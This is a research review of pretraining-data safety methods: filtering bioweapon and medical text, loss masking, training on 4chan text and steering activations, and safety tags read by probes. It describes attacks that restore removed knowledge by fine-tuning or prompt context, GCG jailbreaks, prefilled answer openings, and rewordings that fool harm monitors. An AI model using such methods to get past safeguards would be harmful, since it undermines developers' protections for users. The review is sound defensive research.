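Tags and verdicts leave harmful text in the corpus, where a model can still learn from it. A developer can instead remove the text before training. A model that has never read how to grow a dangerous pathogen can't recall the method, whatever the prompt. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue against control tokens because conditional training still teaches a model the harmful knowledge, which a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) might bring out.

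Some developers already filter their data. OpenAI removed text about hazardous biology from the training data of an open-weights model, according to a document quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal information, and announces more specific filters for individual harms. But companies publish few details, so most of the public evidence about filtering comes from smaller research models.

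### Filtering out knowledge about biological weapons

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword search looks for technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology documents. A document with two or more of these terms is suspect, which was the case for about 8.4% of the pretraining documents.
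2. A small classifier reads the suspect documents and decides which ones to remove.

The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every suspect document, knowing they would lose harmless biology texts too.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%, where random guessing would score 25%. Filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over random guessing. In a harder format, where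 the models rated each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, erasing a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model did not get significantly worse at harmless science questions, code or prose. However, the unfiltered model had little weapons knowledge to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect models that could help someone build a weapon.

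One study's most useful finding may be that the classifier that scores best on test documents can still be a poor filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier on artificial documents. But when the researchers added it as a second check after a smaller, fine-tuned classifier, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

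### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter can remove one sentence about treating malaria from a travel article only by discarding the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead used a classifier that labels each token. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving closely related subjects such as biology.

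One study tested two ways of filtering medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also masks the loss and replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

After token removal, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods were more effective in larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but filtering did not affect their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine.

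Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt.

### Putting the knowledge back

An attacker who has a copy of a filtered model can try to teach it what the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added in post-training typically fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful subjects.

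These attacks took only about 17 hours on two processors, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material could be much harder to assemble.

A newer experiment suggests that filtering is far less durable. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) removed the fifth of a corpus most related to medicine and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. With token filtering, reaching that level took 230,000 tokens.

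The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers define recovery differently and Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models. A model may get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their style and common vocabulary, but to answer questions about pathogens it needs particular facts, which take longer to learn. How long filtering remains effective therefore depends on which ability an attacker needs. Neither experiment measured the ability to carry out a dangerous project.

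Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to slow recovery. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The attack then needed 2.09 million tokens, which is about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. The method slightly reduced general ability and made the model somewhat worse at biology. In their smallest model, the attack needed only three times as many tokens as with filtering alone.

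An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it well. A model with a search tool could find such text by itself. Circuit breaking largely prevented models from using text in the prompt this way, and it worked well with filtering. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

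### Dangerous knowledge and harmful behaviour

All of these experiments removed knowledge. A recipe for a nerve agent consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, and a model that has not read them is unlikely to guess them. But an insult such as "The away fans are scum" contains only common words, which a model can learn to combine from almost any text. Obeying harmful requests also comes from a general habit of following instructions, so a model with that habit has to learn which ones to refuse.

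O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering gives lasting protection only against harms that depend on precise knowledge. They tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary pretraining data and one on data that Maini and colleagues had filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning on harmful examples, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing several examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. This fits the higher attack success rate (ASR) that Maini and colleagues found after training on only the safest texts.

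Prabhumoye and colleagues found that removing harmful text makes a model less abusive in ordinary use. However, there is evidence that removal withstands attacks only when the aim is to keep the model from learning certain knowledge. Those tests used harmless subjects such as medicine as substitutes for weapons expertise, because researchers cannot safely publish tests of real weapons expertise and their models are too small to have much of it.

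### Harder to recognise, harder to refuse

The classic objection to filtering is that a model needs to have read toxic text to recognise it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues provided the main early evidence for this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of the web corpus C4, after removing documents above various toxicity scores. Stricter filters made the models' output less toxic but also made the models worse at identifying toxic text, even after the researchers fine-tuned every model on that task.

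Toxicity filtering also hurt question answering on unrelated subjects. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data and lowered the average score by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of training data may explain the drop, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a filter for low-quality text removed 54% of the data and still raised the average by 0.7%. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8%, raised the average by 1.7% and gave the best results on identifying toxicity.

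These models are old and small, and later results are mixed. Prabhumoye and colleagues' largest model trained on filtered text recognised offensive text better than their standard model, which was trained on the same amount of text.

The objection seems even weaker for knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal then refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, but not noticeably more ordinary ones. They think it learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. That shortcut works for medical terms the model has rarely seen, but not for an insult made of everyday words. The shortcut also depends on the type of filter, since the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

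### Harmful answers from safe data

Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. Li and colleagues built MedSafetyWorld to test this. This artificial world contains invented links between drugs and their effects, and each link can appear in the training text in two directions.

| Kind of statement | Example | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
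| Forward-safe | Drug A lowers blood pressure | No |
| Forward-unsafe | Drug B causes heart failure | No |
| Reverse-safe | One way to lower blood pressure is drug A | No |
| Reverse-unsafe | One way to cause heart failure is drug B | Yes |

The second statement is a useful warning about a side effect. The fourth gives the same fact in reply to someone who wants to hurt another person. Some effects occur only when two drugs are taken together, so the warnings include dangerous combinations.

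Li and colleagues trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text, then taught them to refuse harmful requests. All the models refused when asked plainly. The researchers then attacked the models by supplying the first word or marker of an answer, or by fine-tuning them on harmless questions about which drug produces a safe effect. They counted an attack as successful if the model named a correct drug.

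| Treatment of the pretraining text | ASR, supplied opening | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements with unsafe effects removed | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first model's training data contained no harmful statements, but it did include the fact that drug B causes heart failure. It also included many safe facts stated in both directions, from which the model could learn to reverse a fact. Rewriting did worse, probably because a statement that calls an effect dangerous can still reveal which drug causes it.

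Removing every mention of an unsafe effect stopped the attacks but lowered general accuracy from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had too little data left to answer safe questions well. However, their accuracy test includes questions about side effects, which this model had no way to learn. If a third of the test were such questions and the model got them all wrong, accuracy would fall from 73.5% to 49% with no change on the other questions. The whole drop may therefore come from questions about side effects. That would still be a serious problem, since a medical assistant should know which drugs are dangerous together.

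The safety verdicts from Li and colleagues' own method gave the best balance, with 75.0% accuracy. The model retained the dangerous facts but had learned not to use them. This protection is weaker once an attacker controls the model. In their experiments on real text, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate of a model with verdicts to only 7.0% when the developer could add some of the original safety data and prompt the model to begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, the rate rose to 79.5%.

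MedSafetyWorld makes the harmful inference unusually easy, because the model only has to reverse a single sentence. Building a weapon takes many steps, and some may depend on details that no harmless source contains. The experiment shows that deleting harmful statements can fail, but not how often it would fail with a real corpus.

### Reading harmful text without learning to write it

A developer can also keep harmful text in the corpus and change what the model learns from it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, call their version of this SLUNG. A classifier divides the tokens of a document into a low-risk set $S$ and a high-risk set $R$, and the loss treats them differently:

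$$L = -\sum_{t \in S} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \sum_{t \in R} f(x_t)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is all the text before token $x_t$, including any high-risk tokens. In the masked version, $f$ is zero, so the model gets no reward for predicting a high-risk token. The other version applies the unlikelihood penalty that Korbak and colleagues tested.

Suppose someone writes "The away fans are scum" on a forum, and someone else replies "Please keep it civil". The model is given the insult as context but is trained to predict only the reply. To predict the reply well, it has to recognise that the first comment was offensive.

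Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had carefully filtered its corpus for toxicity. They continued its pretraining on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from toxic Reddit documents. With ordinary training, the model became better at recognising toxic comments but also wrote many more of them. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxicity even better than the ordinarily trained model and produced much less of it. The advantage remained after the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. Training on only the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition, which supports the view that a model has to see some toxic text to learn to recognise it.

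The unlikelihood version made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, perhaps because the penalty pushed it away from Reddit's overall style. The masked version did not have this problem, and it also handled increasing amounts of toxic text better.

Another experiment shows why the method suits abusive language better than dangerous knowledge. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk. The model used a name in 34.3% of its answers after ordinary training, but the masked version did so in only 4.1%. The masked version still learned much of the information around the names. It answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training and 3.5% before fine-tuning.

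When developers mask the loss on harmful text, the model isn't trained to produce that text, but it still reads it as context and can learn to understand it. This is what a developer worried about copyrighted names or slurs wants. If the masked text is instructions for a weapon, however, the model could still learn most of the procedure. Rathi and Radford's results also suggest that masking the loss removes less knowledge than hiding the words completely. Restoring medical knowledge by fine-tuning took about four times as many tokens when they had hidden the medical words as when they had only masked the loss.

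Wang and colleagues did not test their models against jailbreaks or harmful fine-tuning. They also started from a model that had finished nearly all of its pretraining, so it is unclear how well the method would work if used from the start of pretraining.

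## Leaving harmful text unlabelled and steering the model afterwards

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on toxic text with no labels, loss masking or rewriting. The model writes more toxic text than one trained on clean data, but the paper argues that the model's toxicity is easier to remove afterwards, for instance by steering its activations.

Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filters make models worse at identifying toxic text, and there is evidence that fine-tuning doesn't remove a model's ability to write such text. The argument for keeping harmful text in training is that if developers can't erase this knowledge, they may as well strengthen it. A concept that appears often in training should get a more distinct direction in the activations, so an operator can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities.

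### Superposition and entanglement

A model has to represent far more concepts, or features, than its activations have dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature a direction, which is a pattern across many activations, and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because only a few features are relevant to any one piece of text, so overlapping features rarely interfere.

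Steering can have side effects, however, when directions overlap. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 (identical) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). If the directions for toxicity and sport have a cosine similarity of 0.8, shifting the activations by 5 units against toxicity also shifts them by 4 units against sport. With a similarity of 0.1, the shift against sport is only half a unit.

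Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. The formula takes the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) averages the same quantity over all features to measure superposition.

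When $N$ features share $M$ dimensions and $N$ is larger than $M$, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. A result known as the Welch bound limits how low the largest entanglement can be:

$$\max_i E_i \geq \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

For three features in two dimensions, the bound is 0.5, which the model reaches by spacing the directions evenly. It can make one feature less entangled only by making the others more entangled. For example, with directions at 0°, 80° and 100°, the first feature has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94.

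*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why frequent features tend to get directions with less interference. Interference raises the loss whenever the affected feature appears, so the same overlap adds more loss for a common feature than for a rare one.

### The toy experiment

To test the effect of frequency, Li, Chen and colleagues trained a tiny language model with four layers and four dimensions. Its training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, which are simple generators that arrange the same four symbols by different rules. One might repeat A-B-C-D and another A-C-B-D. Each chain has four unique sequences, and each sequence counts as a feature. With $N = 12$ and $M = 4$, the bound is

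$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11 \times 4}} \approx 0.43$$

The model cannot quite reach even this value, because at most six lines in four-dimensional space can all meet at the same angle.

The researchers made one chain rare, then gradually increased its share of the data, training ten models on each mixture. Features from the common chains had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features from the rare chain were more entangled at first, but their entanglement fell sharply to near that level as they became more frequent.

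This supports the claim that rare features are more entangled, but the rare features only came to match the common ones. The toy model is also unusually crowded. With 100,000 features in 1,024 dimensions, the bound would be only 0.03, so a larger model would not have to entangle toxicity strongly with other features because of lack of space alone.

Some overlap may also be useful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that overlap can reflect real relations between meanings, and that forcing features apart may distort them. It might be appropriate for a model to represent toxicity close to anger, for example. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a small network stored its 522 most frequent words in a linear form of superposition, which can exploit correlations between words, and 4,073 other words in a non-linear form. Frequency therefore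 affects how a network stores a feature, but a frequent feature does not always get its own direction.

### Adding 4chan to the corpus

For the main experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained models based on the open model Olmo-1B on mixtures of C4 and text from 4chan. They treat C4 as almost free of toxicity and the 4chan text as almost entirely toxic. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 fixed, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, and trained two models on each mixture.

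The toxic text did little harm to general ability. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks stayed at 51% to 52%. The models also became steadily better at classifying statements from ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups.

To see whether toxicity was easier to read from the activations, the researchers trained a linear probe on each of the 384 attention heads in each model. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The probes were trained on about 7,200 ToxiGen statements and tested on about 1,800 others. Their average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model.

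The gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with high accuracy. These heads matter most for steering, which changes only the 30 most accurate ones.

A more accurate probe does not prove that toxicity has a more separate direction. Li, Chen and colleagues say toxicity is also less entangled in the larger models, but they measured entanglement only in the toy model.

They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and about 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid", "worst" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews". The direction may therefore partly represent the targets of abuse, in which case steering against it could also discourage harmless mentions of them.

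### What steering achieved, and at what cost

The researchers steered with inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of the 30 chosen heads while the model generates text. They used 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the output with Perspective API on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured the damage by recording each model's loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

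| Training text and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| MEDA labels | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| INST labels | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
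| 10% 4chan, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompt asking for respectful text | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The ToxiGen results strongly support this approach. Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text had a toxicity score of 49.5, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. Weak steering reduced these scores to 16.3 and 36.3, at nearly the same loss. Even strong steering reduced the clean model's score only to 19.8.

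On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage is much smaller. At similar levels of toxicity, the clean model scored 20.4 at a loss of 2.72, while the weakly steered 4chan model scored 20.1 at 2.65. With stronger steering, the clean model scored 13.3 at 2.88 and the 4chan model 14.3 at 2.85. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that weak steering of the 4chan model beats every baseline at the lowest loss, but it beat them all only on ToxiGen toxicity. The strongly steered clean model was less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, and prompting or weakly steering the clean model gave a slightly lower loss.

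Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, which means the typical probability it assigned to the correct next token fell by about 46%. Some of the model's very low toxicity may therefore come from worse writing in general.

The losses also fit poorly with the proposed explanation. If toxicity had a more separate direction in the 4chan model, the same steering strength should damage that model less. But loss rose equally in both models at the weak setting, and about twice as much in the 4chan model at the other two settings. The same setting may shift the two models' activations by different amounts, which would make this comparison unfair. Still, weak steering removed far more toxicity from the 4chan model for the same increase in loss.

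### The comparison with labels

MEDA and INST, which train a model on text with toxicity labels, did almost as well on ToxiGen as weak steering of the 4chan model. But on RealToxicityPrompts, they barely improved on the untreated clean model.

This comparison may understate how well labels work. For MEDA, Li, Chen and colleagues labelled each text with its exact toxicity score, although Prabhumoye and colleagues had found this much less effective than using two fixed values. Li, Chen and colleagues also do not say whether the labelled corpus included 4chan text. If it contained only C4, the models had few toxic examples from which to learn what the labels meant.

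The results don't show that leaving toxic text unlabelled is better than labelling it. A better experiment would train two models on the same mixture of C4 and 4chan, with labels in only one model's data.

### Fine-tuning and adversarial prompts

Toxic pretraining data also made ordinary post-training more effective, slightly for supervised fine-tuning and much more for direct preference optimisation (DPO). After supervised fine-tuning, the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text scored 37.6 on ToxiGen, where lower is better, compared with 39.3 for the clean model. After DPO, the scores were 27.5 and 38.9.

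The gain from DPO was even larger on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 4chan model scored 13.0 and the clean model 29.7. The 4chan model's loss was 2.73, so DPO made it about as non-toxic as strong steering made the clean model, with much less damage. The two kinds of fine-tuning may have given different results because DPO trains on bad responses as well as good ones. A model that already distinguishes toxic from harmless text may learn more from that contrast.

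Without steering, the automated attack GCG succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The 15-request difference between the steered models could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's writing more than the clean model's, which could itself make harmful answers less likely.

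### How much toxic text, and compared with what

Steered toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest with 10% 4chan text. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. A rule that more toxic text makes toxicity easier to remove would not explain this rise. For DPO and supervised fine-tuning, the ToxiGen scores were slightly better at 15%. Li, Chen and colleagues recommend that developers find the best share by experiment.

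The models with more toxic text also trained for longer, because 4chan text was added without removing any C4. Models were compared after equal numbers of tokens only on MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%. A tenth more training seems unlikely to explain such a large difference in steering on ToxiGen, but there was no equal-length steering test to rule it out.

The 4chan text also differs from C4 in slang, style and format. Adding harmless forum posts to another model's training data would have shown whether the toxicity itself made the difference. Wang and colleagues' experiment with Reddit text suggests that it did, at least for recognising toxic comments, since training on only the harmless sentences did not help.

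### Does frequency make a concept linear?

More direct evidence on frequency comes from a study of factual knowledge. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they looked for one linear transformation that turns the model's activations for the subject into its activations for the answer. They then used the transformation to edit the activations, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet.

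The success of these edits correlated strongly with how often a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the training text ($r = 0.82$). The edits nearly always worked once the average count passed about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It did not matter how early in pretraining a model reached its threshold.

A model can also recall facts that it does not represent in this linear form. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still gave the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time.

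These results fit the argument for toxic data, but they are correlations and cover only facts. The frequency of toxicity is harder to count because toxicity is a property of whole statements. The thresholds suggest that larger models may need fewer examples, although three models are too few to establish this. If the same is true of toxicity, adding toxic text might help a large model less than it helped Olmo-1B.

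Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a larger model, OLMo-3-7B, in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They looked for directions in the model's activations that control traits such as "evil". They prompted the model to express a trait or its opposite, then took the difference between the average activations. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and the effect of the "evil" direction levelled off by about 12 billion tokens. Directions from early in pretraining still worked on the fully post-trained model.

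Traits that are common and simple in web text appeared earliest, while humour had barely emerged by the end of training. Frequency seems to matter, but the model's standard corpus contained enough examples of cruelty to produce a steerable direction very early. The models trained on 4chan received at most 25.7 billion tokens in total, so some of their advantage might disappear in a longer run, which would give a model trained on ordinary web text more chances to learn the concept. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how well a direction could add a trait, and removing one without side effects may be harder.

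### From a readable concept to a controllable one

Other experiments support the link between reading a concept and steering it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 24 concept families across five models. A measure of how accessible a concept was to a simple linear method predicted the maximum effect of steering, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

Steering that works on average can still fail on individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering increased the intended behaviour on average but shifted 29% to 43% of samples away from it. Steering was more reliable when the examples used to find the steering direction were more consistent with each other. Average toxicity scores, like those for the 4chan models, can hide such failures.

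None of these studies repeats the experiment with toxic text. The closest later test, by Rathi and Radford, concerns medicine. Linear probes distinguished medical words from other words almost as well in models trained on filtered text as in unfiltered models, and the gap shrank as the models grew. The probes were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, as one would expect if filtered models recognise medical text mainly by its unfamiliarity.

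Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words, so Rathi and Radford see no contradiction between their work and the results on toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues likewise apply the argument for "bad data" only to harmful tendencies, not to precise knowledge. A developer could therefore keep abusive forum threads in the corpus and still remove weapons instructions.

For toxicity, there is also evidence for the opposite approach, suppressing the effect of toxic text during training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) does this by finding toxic tokens with influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to a behaviour. Toxicity was up to ten times lower than in an untreated model and up to three times lower than with baseline methods such as DPO. A model can therefore become much less toxic without first learning to write toxic text well.

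Steering also works only while someone applies it, so anyone who downloads the 4chan model can run it without steering, and it is then more toxic than the clean model. DPO avoids this by changing the model's parameters, but Li, Chen and colleagues did not test whether its effect survives further fine-tuning.

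## Whether labels and early exposure make harm easier to read from the model

Adding 4chan text to a corpus raised the accuracy of linear probes for toxicity by about one percentage point. Sam and colleagues tested whether tags and curated safety data also make harm easier to read from the model, and whether introducing them earlier in pretraining makes a difference.

### Starting the safety data at different times

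Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the curated data from *Safety Pretraining* at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before introducing it, they used only safe text. They ran the schedules with and without the harmfulness tag.

They then trained a linear probe for each model on 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts, using the last layer's activations at the final token of each text. They scored the probe on other texts by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random unsafe text gets a higher score than a random safe one:

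$$\text{AUC} = P\big(w \cdot h_{\text{unsafe}} > w \cdot h_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two unsafe texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the unsafe text scores higher in three of the four unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

An earlier start led to a higher AUC, both before and after post-training. The effect was slight without tags and clearer with them, and the model that had tags from the start had the highest AUC. The first and 13th layers showed similar trends, but the last layer separated the texts best. Sam and colleagues repeated each probe five times but appear to have pretrained each model only once, so the smaller differences could be chance variation between pretraining runs.

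### The most separable models were not always the safest

If clearer separation were enough to make a model safer, the models that started earliest should also have behaved most safely. The table shows which starting time gave the safest behaviour in each test.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful continuations by the base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
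| Harmful requests after benign fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

According to the abstract, introducing safety data earlier generally makes models more robust. Most of the SafeBeam results fit this, but with ordinary decoding, the best models were trained on safe text for a while before the safety data was introduced. Sam and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that safety data introduced too early may interfere with basic learning and leave the model with shallow rules about harm, whereas a model that has already learned language well might learn the same material more deeply.

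The probes and SafeBeam both depend on the model's last-layer activations, which helps explain why their results agree. The probes read these activations directly, while SafeBeam uses the tag's probability, which the model computes from them. The two results are therefore closely related, and neither independently confirms the other. Even so, they disagreed under GCG.

Starting early had only minor drawbacks. General ability was about the same or slightly better. With ordinary decoding, models that started at 0% or 20% answered slightly more harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more harmless requests, but their answers were more often helpful.

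### What tags build into the last layer

The strongest probe result comes from the last layer of models trained to predict a tag, and such models have to store information about harm there. Let $h$ be the last-layer activations after a final rescaling. The model has a list of weights $u_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, including the tag, and computes the tag's probability as follows:

$$\log p(\text{tag} \mid \text{text}) = u_{\text{tag}} \cdot h - \log \sum_v \exp(u_v \cdot h)$$

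The first term has the same form as a linear probe, with $u_{\text{tag}}$ as the weights. Suppose the model gives the tag a probability of 4% after a harmful passage and 0.04% after a safe one. If the second term is the same for both passages, the first term must differ by $\log 100$, or about 4.6. Learning to predict the tag therefore means learning a separation of harmful and safe text in the last layer that is nearly linear, but not exactly, because the second term varies from text to text.

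The 13th layer is more informative because the model does not compute the tag's probability directly from it. Similar trends there suggest that models with an early start compute something about harm well before the output. But the middle layers also have to prepare the tag prediction, so they are not fully independent evidence.

The models without tags give the cleanest test of whether curated text alone has this effect, because they were never trained to predict whether text was harmful. However, they were trained on many refusals, which also depend on recognising harmful requests. Introducing the curated text earlier improved their separability only slightly.

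*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, gives another reason for caution about last layers. Probes could read the count from certain final-layer activations, but replacing those activations no longer changed the model's answer. Replacing middle-layer activations did change the answer, even though probes recovered little information about the count from them.

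### Labels and surface cues

The probe and the tags also use much the same standard of harm. GPT-4o-mini labelled the texts for the probe using the scoring instructions from *Safety Pretraining*, and its scores had also guided where the tags went. Training on the tags therefore prepares a model for this particular test. If GPT-4o-mini fails to flag politely worded fraud, for example, a probe could miss it too and still get a high AUC. Labels from people, or from a classifier with a different definition of harm, would make a fairer test.

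A probe may also pick up features that merely accompany harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts relied on typical phrasing and trigger words. In one setup, accuracy was above 99% on four test sets but fell to between 18% and 37% on cleaned versions that controlled for these patterns.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested probes on 15 post-trained models. On prompts similar to the training examples, every method that used activations had an AUC of at least 0.998. The researchers then assembled 2,248 reworded prompts that superficially resembled the wrong class, such as a harmless instruction with violent-sounding words or a harmful request presented as a respectable argument. On these prompts, with 2,000 training examples per class, linear probes at the end of the instruction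 scored 0.81. A classifier that saw only the text, converted into numbers by a separate small model, scored 0.79. With 500 examples per class, the number Sam and colleagues used, the best activation-based method scored 0.77 and the text classifier 0.80.

The activations had one clear advantage, on harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class beat the text classifier by 0.11. But a near-perfect AUC on familiar text is evidently a poor guide to whether a model represents harm in a way that survives rewording.

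All the probes used the same texts, so surface cues alone cannot explain the differences among Sam and colleagues' models. However, tags might only make a model encode trigger words more distinctly. Researchers could test this by running the same probes on harmless texts that sound alarming and harmful texts that sound innocent.

### Earlier safety data or more of it

Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it. If its share of the mixture stayed constant after the switch, a model that started 0% of the way through pretraining saw 2.5 times as much as one that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their main effects are "not monotonic", meaning that more safety data did not consistently make models safer.

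The reply is convincing for ordinary decoding and GCG, where the model with the most safety data did not do best. It is not convincing for the probes, because separability was highest in the models with the most safety data, as it would be if timing had no effect. The same is true of SafeBeam's results without GCG. Separating the effects of timing and amount would require giving every model the same number of safety tokens, spread over different fractions of training.

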